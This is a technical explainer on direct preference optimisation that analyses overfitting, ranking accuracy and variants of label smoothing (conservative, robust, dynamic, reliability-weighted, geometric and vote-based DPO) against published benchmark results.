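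The best stopping point also depends on the task. Policies that kept a higher probability for the preferred responses answered factual questions more accurately, but they didn't always win more comparisons on open-ended prompts.

Loss on held-out pairs is the standard check for overfitting, but in preference training it can fail to show that a model's answers are getting worse. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, tracked Pythia 2.8B during one pass of DPO training on Anthropic's data. GPT-4 judged the model's answers to 500 training prompts, and their win rate began to fall while the loss on test pairs was still improving.

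In ordinary overfitting, a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. This policy got better at predicting verdicts on new pairs, yet it wrote worse answers to prompts from its own training data. Ordinary overfitting can also happen. When Chen and colleagues trained the same kind of model for five passes over the data, its validation loss eventually went up.

Results on test pairs can diverge from win rate because the pairs contain other models' responses, while win rate measures the policy's own responses. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove more generally that only some form of win rate accounts for both people's preferences and how often the model produces each response. They also show that DPO's objective can improve while win rate does not. They recommend saving the policy at intervals and choosing among the saved versions by win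 rate.

### How a policy can be overconfident and still rank a pair wrongly

Chen and colleagues found that a policy trained with DPO often doesn't favour the preferred response in its training pairs, although overfitting to those pairs might be expected to make it do so. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. On most of the common preference datasets they tried, well-known preference-tuned models scored below 60%. On AlpacaFarm, four such models scored between 40% and 42%, or 53% to 54% after an adjustment for length.

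The explanation is that h measures change from the reference model. Write c for the reference model's initial error on a pair, log(π₀(loser)/π₀(winner)). The policy's own log-probability for the winner exceeds that for the loser by h − c, so the ranking becomes correct only when h reaches c. Chen and colleagues express the same condition through the loss, which has to fall to −log σ(βc). With β at 0.1 and every pair starting at a loss of 0.69, the requirement looks like this:

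| Initial error c | Loss at which the ranking flips |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.00005 |

Large initial errors can easily arise because a long response usually has a much lower probability than a short one. Each extra token multiplies the response's probability by a number below one. In the necklace example, the long answer has about 300 more words than the short one. If each extra word lowered the log-probability by 1 and people preferred the long answer, c would be about 300.

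A policy can therefore be overconfident on a pair and still rank it incorrectly. Agarwal and colleagues measured an average h of 73 for DPO. On a pair with c = 100, a policy with that h would still be about 500 billion times more likely to write the losing response than the winning one.

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's data and found that training rarely changed how the models ranked pairs of responses. In the Pythia run they show in detail, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings when validation loss was lowest. It had mostly widened the gap on pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after validation loss had begun to rise.

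Chen and colleagues also calculated how often an ideal DPO policy would rank the AlpacaFarm pairs correctly. Without the adjustment for length, the median over several values of β was between 93% and 99%, far above the 40% to 42% they observed. This comparison probably overstates the failure. Where all the raters of a pair agreed, they set the true preference just below 1, which gives the ideal policy a very large gap. At β = 0.1, a 99/1 split requires an h of 46, while the 70/30 split we assumed for the necklace pair requires 8.5. An ideal policy trained on a 70/30 pair with c = 20 should still favour the loser.

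Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build on this dependence in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They argue that DPO optimises the same objective as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) only if the best policy under that objective favours the preferred response in every pair. In the notation used here, c must be smaller than the true difference in reward divided by β. Otherwise, they say, DPO merely improves on the reference model, and the loss can fall while the losing response remains more likely than the preferred one.

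Their condition correctly identifies the pairs on which the best policy would disagree with people. It's less clear that the two methods differ on those pairs. The first section's derivation of the DPO loss placed no condition on c, and with enough votes on each pair the DPO optimum is h = (r(A) − r(B))/β, whichever response the reference model favoured. Chen and colleagues give a single formula for the optimum of both methods. Yang and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the best RLHF policy also prefers the loser on such pairs, and consider this a proper trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model.

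With a single hard label, the RLHF and DPO objectives do differ, but in the other direction. The best RLHF policy for a contested pair has a finite h, while DPO keeps increasing h and, with unlimited training, would eventually correct any ranking.

The gradient's push weakens as the margin grows. The factor 1 − σ(βh) in the gradient starts at one half, whatever the initial error. By the time the policy is about to correct the ranking, the factor has fallen to 0.30 if the initial error c is 8.5, and to 0.007 if c is 50. The trap Yang and colleagues describe is therefore a serious obstacle only when the initial error is large. In that case, escaping it by training longer would require a gap far larger than a 70/30 preference justifies, and large gaps have reduced quality in practice.

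Yang and colleagues propose a constraint that requires the policy to favour the preferred response outright, and they report state-of-the-art results on standard benchmarks. With a hard label, this constraint makes the policy follow the recorded preference even if most people would have chosen the other response. Chen and colleagues instead recommend reducing the initial error by starting from a stronger reference model or by collecting new preference pairs from the policy as it trains.

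## Smoothing every label by the same amount

Collecting new preference pairs takes time and money. A developer can instead soften the existing labels, for instance by replacing every 1 with 0.9. This gives the DPO loss a finite optimum, but it's less clear that it produces a better model, because the 0.9 carries no information about any particular pair.

### One draw of the label or many

Write m for the margin βh, with A as the first response. The usual loss for a soft label p is the cross-entropy

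−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

Suppose a new person judges the pair each time it comes up in training, and training uses their verdict as a hard label. They pick A with probability p, which gives a loss of −log σ(m), and B with probability 1 − p, which gives −log σ(−m). The expected loss is the cross-entropy above, so training on the soft label p is the same, on average, as training on fresh hard labels. This loss is lowest when the margin equals the log-odds of p, as *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives.

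A fixed dataset keeps one sampled label for each pair. When the necklace pair is at its correct margin of 0.85, updates from freshly sampled labels would cancel on average, but a stored label for A pushes the margin in the same direction every time it is used.

The difference matters only when training reuses labels. On the first pass, each label is a fresh sample that the policy hasn't trained on, so hard labels give the same average gradient as the true preferences would, and soft labels only remove random variation. The Pythia models in the previous section got worse within a single pass, so even perfectly accurate soft labels might not have prevented their decline.

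### Conservative DPO

Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the original DPO paper, proposed conservative DPO in a 2023 note. It assumes that every recorded label is wrong with the same small probability e, and uses 1 − e as the soft label for every recorded winner. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, give the loss as

−(1 − e) log σ(m) − e log σ(−m)

where m now compares the recorded winner with the recorded loser. This is also the average loss that DPO would have if someone flipped each label with probability e, afresh at every step. The slope is σ(m) − (1 − e), which is zero at

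m = log((1 − e)/e)

When e is 0.1, the target margin is log 9, or about 2.2. If β is also 0.1, the target for h is 22, which multiplies the odds of writing the winner rather than the loser by about 3.5 billion. This target is still far below the average h of 73 that Agarwal and colleagues measured for DPO. If the margin passes 2.2, the slope changes sign and training reduces the margin. The size of the slope beyond that point never exceeds e, whereas IPO's grows in proportion to the overshoot.

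Changing e and β can move the target for h a lot, and for a pair with a single label, this target is the only number they determine. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024), in *Would I Lie To You?*, used conservative DPO in place of a KL penalty to keep a 551-million-parameter model near its starting point. They set e to 0.25 and β to 0.6, which puts the target for h at 1.8 and multiplies the odds by only about six. *C2-DPO* notes that conservative DPO, like IPO, avoids a vanishing KL constraint.

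### Robust DPO

Conservative DPO doesn't correct the errors that flipped labels cause. If annotators' mistakes flip 10% of labels at random, a 70/30 preference appears in the data as 66/34, and a 99/1 preference as roughly 89/11. Even with very many votes on each pair, DPO would settle at margins of 0.66 and 2.1 instead of 0.85 and 4.6. Conservative DPO would shrink them further, because its smoothing acts like a second round of flips.

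Chowdhury and colleagues designed robust DPO to undo the bias. Write L(m) for the DPO loss, −log σ(m). Their loss is

[(1 − e) L(m) − e L(−m)] / (1 − 2e)

When e is 0.1, this equals 1.125 L(m) − 0.125 L(−m). Flipping a label swaps the winner and loser, which changes the sign of m. If each label has a 10% chance of being flipped, the L(−m) terms cancel on average, leaving exactly L(m), the loss on clean data.

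Since L(−m) = L(m) + m, the three losses on a single label simplify to:

- **DPO:** L(m)
- **Conservative DPO:** L(m) + e × m
- **Robust DPO:** L(m) − (e/(1 − 2e)) × m

As m grows, L(m) approaches zero and the extra term dominates, which makes the loss rise in conservative DPO and fall without limit in robust DPO. With e at 0.1, the robust DPO loss on a single pair is about −1.25 at a margin of 10 and −12.5 at a margin of 100. Robust DPO therefore pushes the margin up harder than DPO does, and the margin can settle at a finite value only if other votes oppose the recorded one.

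The margins below are where each loss would settle with e at 0.1:

| Share of recorded votes for A | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.66 (a 70/30 preference after flips) | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| 0.892 (a 99/1 preference after flips) | 2.11 | 1.47 | 4.60 |
| 1 (including any single vote) | infinite | 2.20 | infinite |

Robust DPO recovers the true margins in the middle rows, but most preference data falls in the last row. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound for robust DPO under assumptions that keep h within a fixed range, so their theory doesn't cover margins that grow without limit. In their bound for simple models, label noise multiplies the number of pairs needed by 1/(1 − 2e)², which is about 1.6 when e is 0.1 and 25 when e is 0.4.

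### Training on deliberately flipped labels

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on writing positive film reviews, a task with a known right answer. They used GPT-2 large, fine-tuned on IMDb reviews, to generate four continuations of the first 20 tokens of each review. A sentiment classifier scored the continuations, and the higher-scoring one in each pair was labelled as preferred. The researchers discarded pairs with scores within 0.1 of each other, flipped each remaining label with 40% probability, and trained on 10,000 pairs for 1,000 steps in batches of 16.

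| Loss | Mean sentiment score after 400 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SLiC | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Conservative DPO and IPO, which both have finite targets, scored lowest. This is good evidence that robust DPO can correct random flips, but the task suits it unusually well. The flips were uniform, as the method assumes. The classifier would also label a given pair the same way every time, so no preference was divided and a very large margin was appropriate. If conservative DPO used the actual flip rate, its target margin was only 0.41. The score measured only positive sentiment, so a policy could drift far from the reference model without lowering its score.

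Smoothing did help when the same researchers trained a reward model on the noisy pairs and then optimised a policy against it by reinforcement learning. The mean score was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with the conservative version and 0.94 with the robust one.

In a second test, on Anthropic's dialogue data, they flipped no labels. They tried four values of e for robust DPO, found that 0.1 worked best, and used that value for conservative DPO too. With Llama 2 7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, DPO by 45.8% and conservative DPO by 39.2%. Conservative DPO might have done better with a value of e chosen for it.

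Later comparisons give a different ranking. They use AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rates here are adjusted for answer length. In *RE-PO*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct and got win rates of 40.8% with DPO, 41.3% with smoothed labels and 37.3% with robust DPO. On Mistral 7B, the same three methods gave 28.5%, 29.7% and 28.1%.

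Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, tuned e for conservative DPO between 0.05 and 0.3. Conservative DPO beat DPO when the starting model had generated the responses, but usually did worse than DPO on existing datasets of other models' responses. Overall, on real preference data, uniform smoothing has made little consistent difference, and robust DPO hasn't reliably shown the advantage it has on flipped labels.

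### Close calls and clear preferences

With e at 0.1, the target margin in conservative DPO is 2.2 for every pair. That is too high for the necklace pair, where the margin should be 0.85, and too low for a 99/1 pair, where it should be 4.6. If the one person who judged the necklace pair chose B, the target for A over B is −2.2, which also has the wrong sign.

Choosing e more carefully doesn't solve this. OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so if every pair had the same soft label, 0.726 would best predict a second labeller's choice, which corresponds to a margin of 0.97. But suppose half the pairs in a dataset split people 50/50 and the other half split them 95/5. Two labellers would then agree about 70% of the time, and the best constant label would give every pair a margin of 0.86. The correct margins are 0 for the 50/50 pairs and 2.9 for the 95/5 pairs.

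Some methods adjust each label by its own amount. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes conservative DPO with a graded label for each pair in place of one smoothing constant. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair. Its loss ignores a pair when that probability is 0.5 and can reverse the recorded preference when the probability is higher. Ignoring a pair has a weaker effect than giving it a soft label of 0.5, because the margin on an ignored pair can still grow as the policy trains on similar pairs, while the soft label would pull it back towards zero.

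Without new judgements, a method has to estimate these values from the existing dataset. Two recent methods use the policy's own predictions, which reflect what it has learned from other pairs.

### Labels that change during training

Rashidinejad and Tian, at Meta, focus on responses with few comparisons, where chance can easily decide the label. If response A's reward is 1 higher than response B's, B still wins 27% of the time. They prove, in examples with three responses, that a single win by the worse response can lead both DPO and IPO to a clearly worse policy, even though the examples limit how far the policy can move. This happens at least about 10% of the time, however large the rest of the dataset is.

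POWER-DL combines a new loss called POWER with dynamic labels. Each label starts at 1, and each update moves it a fraction γ of the way towards the value that would make the gradient zero. For a pair with one vote, that value is the policy's current implied probability that the recorded winner is better. If γ is 0.1 and the implied probability stays at 0.5, the first two updates lower the label to 0.95 and then 0.905. Training also raises the implied probability, and the pair stops changing the policy once the label equals that probability.

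For a pair with one vote, the equations in their simplified analysis put the final margin at

m = m₀ + c × (1 − σ(m))

where m₀ is the starting margin and c is the speed at which training moves the margin, divided by the speed at which the label moves. Starting from zero, m ends at about 0.4 if c is 1 and 1.6 if c is 10. More comparisons of the same pair increase c, and Rashidinejad and Tian prove that frequently compared pairs approach their actual vote share while rarely compared ones stay near their starting point.

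Most preference datasets, however, have only one vote per pair, so c would be the same for the necklace pair as for a pair everyone agrees on. Any difference in how the policy treats the two pairs would have to come from its starting point or from what it has learned on similar pairs.

Rashidinejad and Tian tested the method on Llama 3 8B with about 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2 and 61,000 from UltraFeedback. For each dataset they used either the existing responses or new ones that the starting model had generated before training. The table gives win rates in per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, then on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts:

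| Data | DPO | Conservative DPO | POWER | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, existing responses | 18.5 / 10.0 | 19.1 / 8.5 | 29.6 / 19.0 | 31.5 / 21.5 |
| HelpSteer2, starting model's responses | 40.9 / 29.6 | 42.3 / 34.4 | 43.5 / 31.5 | 47.2 / 34.8 |
| UltraFeedback, existing responses | 22.5 / 13.3 | 21.1 / 11.4 | 23.7 / 16.0 | 27.0 / 17.3 |
| UltraFeedback, starting model's responses | 44.2 / 38.4 | 45.0 / 39.5 | 46.9 / 38.0 | 49.0 / 41.5 |

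Dynamic labels raised the win rate in every setting, by 2.0 to 3.6 points on AlpacaEval and 1.3 to 3.5 points on Arena-Hard. The largest gain over DPO was 13 points, in the first row, but most of it came from POWER, which drops the reference model, adjusts for response length and adds a term that directly raises the probability of preferred responses. The results don't show how much dynamic labels would help plain DPO.

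It's also unclear how much the labels changed. The UltraFeedback runs made two passes through the data, with γ at 0.1 for the existing responses. If a label changes only when its pair comes up, it would still be at least 0.9 on the second pass. A gain of 3.3 points on AlpacaEval seems large for so little smoothing.

RE-PO tries to estimate whether each label is correct. It gives each annotator a reliability η, the probability that their label matches an assumed error-free preference. Bayes' rule combines this with the policy's prediction:

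w = ησ(m) / (ησ(m) + (1 − η)σ(−m))

The result, w, is the soft label for the next training step. The average w of an annotator's labels updates that annotator's reliability. At the start of training, m is 0, so w equals η. If η is 0.9, the first step is identical to conservative DPO with e at 0.1.

If the policy strongly disagrees with a label, with a margin of −5, RE-PO's w is 0.06 and the push towards the recorded winner is 0.05, compared with 0.99 under DPO. The push can become very weak, but it doesn't reverse, although Cao and colleagues write that a low w can reverse it. Their algorithm recalculates w from the current policy before each step, which keeps w above σ(m) as long as η is above one half. For the same reason, RE-PO has no finite target margin on a pair with one vote. It reduces the influence of labels that look wrong, but the margin on a correctly labelled pair can keep growing.

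Adding RE-PO to DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% on Mistral 7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% on Llama 3 8B. Cao and colleagues also applied it to three other losses, including IPO. Across the four losses and two models, it beat uniform smoothing in six of eight comparisons. The Mistral gain depends heavily on the initial reliability setting. Starting at 0.9 gave 35.5%, but 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55 all gave around 31%. The main results use the setting that did best on this same benchmark, so they probably overstate the improvement.

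Cao and colleagues also added flipped labels to copies of UltraFeedback and trained a small Qwen2.5 model on them. The estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones, including when one of two annotators became steadily less accurate. Their proof that the estimates converge assumes a policy whose implied probabilities match people's true preferences. If the policy were overconfident, the method would treat almost every label that matched the policy's preference as correct.

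RE-PO also improved results on MultiPref, where it estimated a separate reliability for each of 227 annotators. The win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama 3 8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral 7B. But Zhang and colleagues attributed most disagreement in MultiPref to differences in taste, and RE-PO treats those differences as error. Someone who consistently prefers long answers, such as response B on the necklace question, could receive a low reliability because most other annotators prefer short ones. RE-PO would then give that person's votes less weight and push the policy's estimate for the necklace pair above 70%.

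## Graded labels from an AI annotator compared with binary ones

Dynamic labels and reliability estimates are both meant to recover soft labels from binary verdicts. A developer can instead ask the annotator for a graded judgement. This takes little extra work when the annotator is a language model, because the model computes a probability for each possible answer before it gives one.

Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, compared graded labels with binary labels made from the same judgements. A loss that used the graded label as a target for the margin usually produced worse answers than plain DPO, while one that used it to weight each pair produced somewhat better answers.

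### Where graded labels come from

A developer can get graded labels from human annotators by using the share of votes for each response or, as *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes, by asking the annotators for probabilities.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways to get a graded label from a language model. A developer can ask the same question many times and average the answers, ask for a numerical score, or read the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. If the true value were 0.7, averaging ten answers would leave a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Reading the probabilities avoids this sampling error.

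Furuta and colleagues read the probabilities. They showed PaLM 2-L, a large Google model tuned to follow instructions, a prompt and two responses, followed by a phrase such as "The more preferable output is:". They then looked at how likely the model was to continue with "(1)" or "(2)":

p = P("(1)") / (P("(1)") + P("(2)"))

If the model gives "(1)" a probability of 0.56 and "(2)" a probability of 0.24, p is 0.7.

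Language models often favour a response because of its position, so the researchers swapped the two responses, asked again and averaged the results. This reduces the bias, but it can turn two confident judgments into one moderate label. If the short necklace answer scored 0.95 when it came first and 0.15 when it came second, its label would be 0.55, which wrongly suggests that the model found the two responses nearly equal.

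Even without position bias, p measures the model's confidence rather than the share of people who prefer a response. PaLM 2-L could give the short necklace answer 0.95 even though 30% of people in our example prefer the long one.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) and Google's RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, 2023) had already used AI judgements to train a separate reward model for reinforcement learning. Furuta and colleagues cite both projects and took several of their labelling prompts from the RLAIF paper.

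Furuta and colleagues made the binary labels by rounding p, so that the response with the higher probability became the winner. These labels are less noisy than single human judgments, because rounding always picks the response the annotator prefers. The experiment therefore tests the effect of discarding the strength of a preference, but not of recording one person's vote.

### The same number as a target or as a weight

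Conservative DPO can be adapted to graded labels by giving each pair its own label p, the probability that the preferred response is better, instead of using one smoothing constant for all pairs. The label then acts as a target, and the margin between the two responses' implicit rewards settles at log(p/(1 − p)).

Geometric DPO, the method that Furuta and colleagues propose, replaces the probabilities of the two responses with weighted geometric averages. Where DPO has π(A) for the winner and π(B) for the loser, geometric DPO has

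π(A)^p × π(B)^(1−p) and π(A)^(1−p) × π(B)^p

The ratio between these is (π(A)/π(B))^(2p−1). Making the same change to the reference model multiplies h by 2p − 1, and the loss becomes

−log σ((2p − 1)βh)

With p at 1, this is ordinary DPO. With p at 0.5, the weight is zero and the pair has no effect.

The table compares the two losses. The push is the factor in the gradient that raises h, or lowers it when the push is negative. For DPO, the push is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.05 at a margin of 3.

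| Soft label p | Target margin, conservative DPO | Weight, geometric DPO | Push at margin 0, both losses | Push at margin 3, conservative | Push at margin 3, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.40 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.4 | 0.20 | −0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.9 | 0.45 | −0.003 | 0.06 |

With the same β, the two losses start out identical. They diverge as the margin grows because, when p is above 0.5, a larger margin always lowers the geometric DPO loss. Geometric DPO slows training on contested pairs, but it has no finite optimal margin.

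Geometric DPO can push the margin on a contested pair further than DPO does, because the weight that slows the margin's growth at the start also delays the flattening of the loss. For a pair with p at 0.7, trained alone by plain gradient descent, the geometric margin lags behind DPO's until both reach about 3, then overtakes it. Margins can go well past 3 in long runs, as they did in Agarwal and colleagues' DPO run on summarisation.

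Kim and colleagues use the label as a target but make the target more cautious. Their method, DPO-PRO, trains against the worst preference probability within a certain distance of p. For a pair with a positive margin, this adds a penalty of

√(ρp(1 − p)) × margin

where ρ sets the distance and the penalty has an upper limit that matters only for large ρ. The loss is then lowest where the implied probability equals p − √(ρp(1 − p)), or at a margin of zero if that value is below one half. With ρ at 0.05, the target margins for labels of 0.55, 0.7 and 0.95 fall from 0.20, 0.85 and 2.94 to 0, 0.40 and 2.21.

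At p = 1 the penalty disappears and DPO-PRO becomes plain DPO. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method therefore can't help with a dataset of single hard labels unless the developer smooths them first.

### Results with PaLM 2

Furuta and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, a much smaller model than their annotator. They first relabelled existing preference datasets and found that most soft labels were either between 0.5 and 0.55 or above 0.95. To get more labels in between, they paired each dataset's preferred responses with new responses from PaLM 2-L.

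The data included about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries and 86,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data, which was divided into helpful and harmless sets. It also included about 60,000 pairs built from Plasma Plan, a dataset of everyday goals such as seeing a movie. Each Plasma Plan pair contained one plan written by a person and one written by PaLM 2-L.

The table shows how often PaLM 2-L preferred each policy's response to its own. Conservative IPO uses the soft label to set the IPO target, and geometric IPO uses it as a weight.

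| Method | Summaries | Helpful | Harmless | Plasma Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.2% | 62.6% | 62.8% | 47.7% |
| DPO | 16.9% | 86.2% | 75.4% | 83.2% |
| Conservative DPO | 17.2% | 83.3% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Geometric DPO | 19.3% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| IPO | 20.4% | 91.1% | 80.4% | 56.2% |
| Conservative IPO | 19.7% | 90.2% | 81.9% | 55.2% |
| Geometric IPO | 21.9% | 92.6% | 87.2% | 58.7% |

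Geometric DPO beat DPO by two to three points on every dataset. In direct comparisons, responses from the geometric methods beat those from their counterparts about 70% of the time on average. The researchers report that these gains are statistically significant, but they trained each model only once, so their test covers variation between prompts but not between training runs. With 861 test prompts, a win rate near 84% on Plasma Plan has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

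Conservative DPO's deficit on Plasma Plan is harder to attribute to chance. Against plans from GPT-4, geometric DPO won 72.4% of the time, DPO 66.2% and conservative DPO 35.7%. The order was the same when the researchers trained Gemma, Google's open model family. On Plasma Plan, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 82.6% with geometric DPO, 79.6% with DPO and 74.3% with conservative DPO.

IPO's finite target worked well on summaries and dialogue but poorly on plans. It is unclear whether graded labels caused geometric IPO's gains, because Furuta and colleagues also halved β for it, which at least doubles the IPO target. The larger target may explain part of the improvement from 80.4% to 87.2% on the harmless data.

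The published formula for geometric IPO also doesn't follow from its derivation. The derivation multiplies h by 2p − 1 inside the squared loss, which raises the target for h on contested pairs, by a factor of 2.5 at p = 0.7. The published loss instead keeps the same target for every pair and multiplies the whole squared error by (2p − 1)². The paper's table of gradients matches the derived loss, so it is unclear which version the researchers ran.

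### When most labels are moderate

Conservative DPO did much worse when a larger share of the labels were moderate. Furuta and colleagues made a second version of the Plasma Plan data without the pairs labelled 0.8 or higher. On this version, conservative DPO fell from 76.0% to 68.6%, while DPO rose slightly to 84.8% and geometric DPO to 86.9%. With β at 0.1 and every label below 0.8, conservative DPO's target for h is always below 14, compared with 29 for a pair labelled 0.95. A lower target requires less movement of the policy from its starting point.

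The researchers also trained on the original response pairs, whose labels cluster near 0.5 and 1. Conservative DPO now did about as well as DPO. On the summaries, DPO scored 22.9%, conservative DPO 23.1% and geometric DPO 24.4%.

Soft targets did slightly better when models were trained on the helpful and harmless data together. These datasets can conflict, since the helpful data rewards detailed answers and the harmless data rewards brief refusals. On the helpful prompts, DPO scored 71.6%, conservative DPO 72.7% and geometric DPO 74.1%, and the order was the same on the harmless prompts.

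Weighting didn't make the policy less sensitive to wrong labels. With 30% of the Plasma Plan labels flipped at random, geometric DPO fell from 85.5% to 81.1% and DPO from 83.2% to 79.6%. Geometric DPO still scored higher, but its score dropped slightly more.

### Unfamiliar pairs and new responses

Furuta and colleagues also checked how well each policy's margins predicted the AI annotator's verdicts. When they paired PaLM 2-L's plans with human ones, as in training, DPO's margins matched the annotator's verdicts 94.0% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 61.6% when the other plan came from GPT-4 and to 66.3% when it came from GPT-3.5. Conservative DPO had the best average accuracy, and geometric DPO's accuracy fell less than DPO's.

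The method that predicted preferences best produced the least preferred plans. Chen and colleagues had seen a similar mismatch between how well a model predicts preferences and how well it writes, within a single DPO run.

In a final test, the policy generated two new responses to each prompt during training. The labels came either from a reward model or from the policy's own implied preference probability, σ(βh). Geometric DPO did best with both kinds of label. DPO did badly with the policy's own labels because rounding them to 0 or 1 exaggerated weak preferences.

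Conservative DPO can't learn from such self-generated labels, because when p equals σ(βh) the margin is already at its target and the gradient is zero. Geometric DPO still raises the margin for whichever response the policy already favours, even though the label adds no outside information. The reward-model version is more relevant to whether new judgements help.

### Why soft targets did worse

Furuta and colleagues attribute conservative DPO's poor results to a mismatch between modelling preferences and generating text. Conservative DPO trains the model to match the preference probabilities, but the researchers generated text by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. If a mediocre response starts out far more probable than a better one, matching the preference probabilities accurately may not be enough to make the better one more probable.

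An illustrative test used a choice among 100 options, with 500,000 training examples concentrated around two of them. Conservative DPO matched the training data closely, but its most probable option had a low reward. DPO and geometric DPO gave more probability to options with high rewards.

How much this matters depends on β. Suppose the reference model writes the long necklace answer 20 times as often as the short one, but 70% of people prefer the short one, so the label is 0.7. With β at 1, the ideal policy still writes the long answer about nine times as often, and greedy decoding always returns it. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy writes the short answer about 240 times as often. In the 100-option example, which corresponds to β = 1, the policy is held close to its reference model, so the result doesn't show that accurate targets are harmful in general.

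The language-model experiments leave the same question open. On Plasma Plan and the dialogue data, the researchers used β = 0.1 for DPO and conservative DPO but 0.3 for geometric DPO. They tested several values for DPO and geometric DPO on Plasma Plan and found these worked best. They report no such test for conservative DPO, whose target for h would double if β were halved to 0.05. The value chosen for DPO may be too high for conservative DPO, because its loss is lowest at a finite margin.

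With the larger β, geometric DPO increases the influence of clear pairs as well as reducing that of close ones. For a pair with p at 0.95, the product of β and the weight is 0.27, so the pair initially has 2.7 times as much influence as it would under DPO with β at 0.1. A pair with p at 0.55 initially has 0.3 times as much.

All three methods used β = 0.5 on the summaries. Geometric DPO still beat DPO by 2.4 points there, so a difference in β can't explain all of its advantage. Conservative DPO did no worse than DPO on this dataset, but DPO had barely improved on the starting model.

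Plan length might also explain the differences in win rates. In the paper's two sample plans per method, DPO's have 6 and 8 steps, conservative DPO's have 3 and 6, and geometric DPO's have 7 and 11. The methods rank in the same order by win rate, though two samples each are too few to establish that length was the cause. The evaluation prompt asked for complete and informative plans, and the researchers didn't adjust win rates for length.

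Soft targets did worse at these settings, but the evidence doesn't show why. Sampling from the policies would have tested the greedy-decoding explanation, and running conservative DPO with a range of β values would have tested the alternative, but neither was done.

The evaluation also relied heavily on one model family. PaLM 2-L labelled the training pairs, wrote many of the responses and judged the results. The researchers also used it to choose among the last four saved versions of each policy. A method that matched PaLM 2-L's preferences more closely would score higher whether or not people liked its answers. In a separate check on 861 pairs of plans, human judgements agreed with PaLM 2-L's 81.3% of the time. This gives some support for using PaLM 2-L as the judge, but the plans came from PaLM 2-L and GPT-3.5, so the check didn't compare the trained policies.

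### Training on human vote counts

Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, used human votes as soft targets. Their data came from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which records how many votes each comment on a Reddit post received. If two comments have v₁ and v₂ votes, the soft label is

p = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

The constant c pulls the estimate towards one half, most strongly when there are few votes. With c = 1, a count of 101 to 9 gives 0.91 and a count of 15 to 14 gives 0.52. A single vote gives 0.67 instead of 1, which sets a target margin of 0.69.

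The table shows how often an automatic judge preferred each policy's answer to the starting model's. The first number is for prompts from the same dataset and the second for prompts from AlpacaFarm. The standard deviations are about 2 and 1.5 points respectively.

| Method | Pythia 2.8B | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 52.9% / 55.9% | 42.1% / 32.7% |
| Conservative DPO, e = 0.1 | 49.5% / 51.6% | 42.3% / 35.0% |
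| Conservative DPO, e = 0.3 | 50.6% / 49.6% | 48.4% / 52.1% |
| DPO with vote-based targets | 53.4% / 57.1% | 51.8% / 55.4% |
| IPO | 50.9% / 56.4% | 48.8% / 51.9% |
| IPO with vote-based targets | 54.8% / 56.5% | 49.6% / 51.7% |

Vote-based targets made little difference to DPO on Pythia but a large difference on LLaMA. Uniform smoothing with e = 0.3 produced most of the same gain on LLaMA. On AlpacaFarm prompts, uniform smoothing raised DPO's win rate by 19.5 points, and vote-based targets raised it by 22.8. Knowing which pairs were close therefore added about three points over uniform smoothing, which also makes the target finite but treats every pair alike.

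This result conflicts with the poor performance of soft targets on Plasma Plan. A difference in the DPO baselines may explain the conflict. DPO made LLaMA clearly worse than its starting model, so a finite target could improve on DPO considerably by limiting the damage. Furuta and colleagues compared several saved versions of each policy and discarded those whose answers had grown too long, so their DPO policies had probably degraded less.

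Response length also complicates the LLaMA results. The length-adjusted scores for DPO with vote-based targets were 41.4% on the dataset's own prompts and 49.6% on AlpacaFarm. Both are still far above standard DPO's 28.0% and 24.2%, but neither beats the starting model.

The labels are also imperfect. Reddit readers vote on comments one at a time, and an early comment can collect more votes just because more people see it. A vote ratio of 101 to 9 is therefore not equivalent to a side-by-side comparison of two responses by 110 people.

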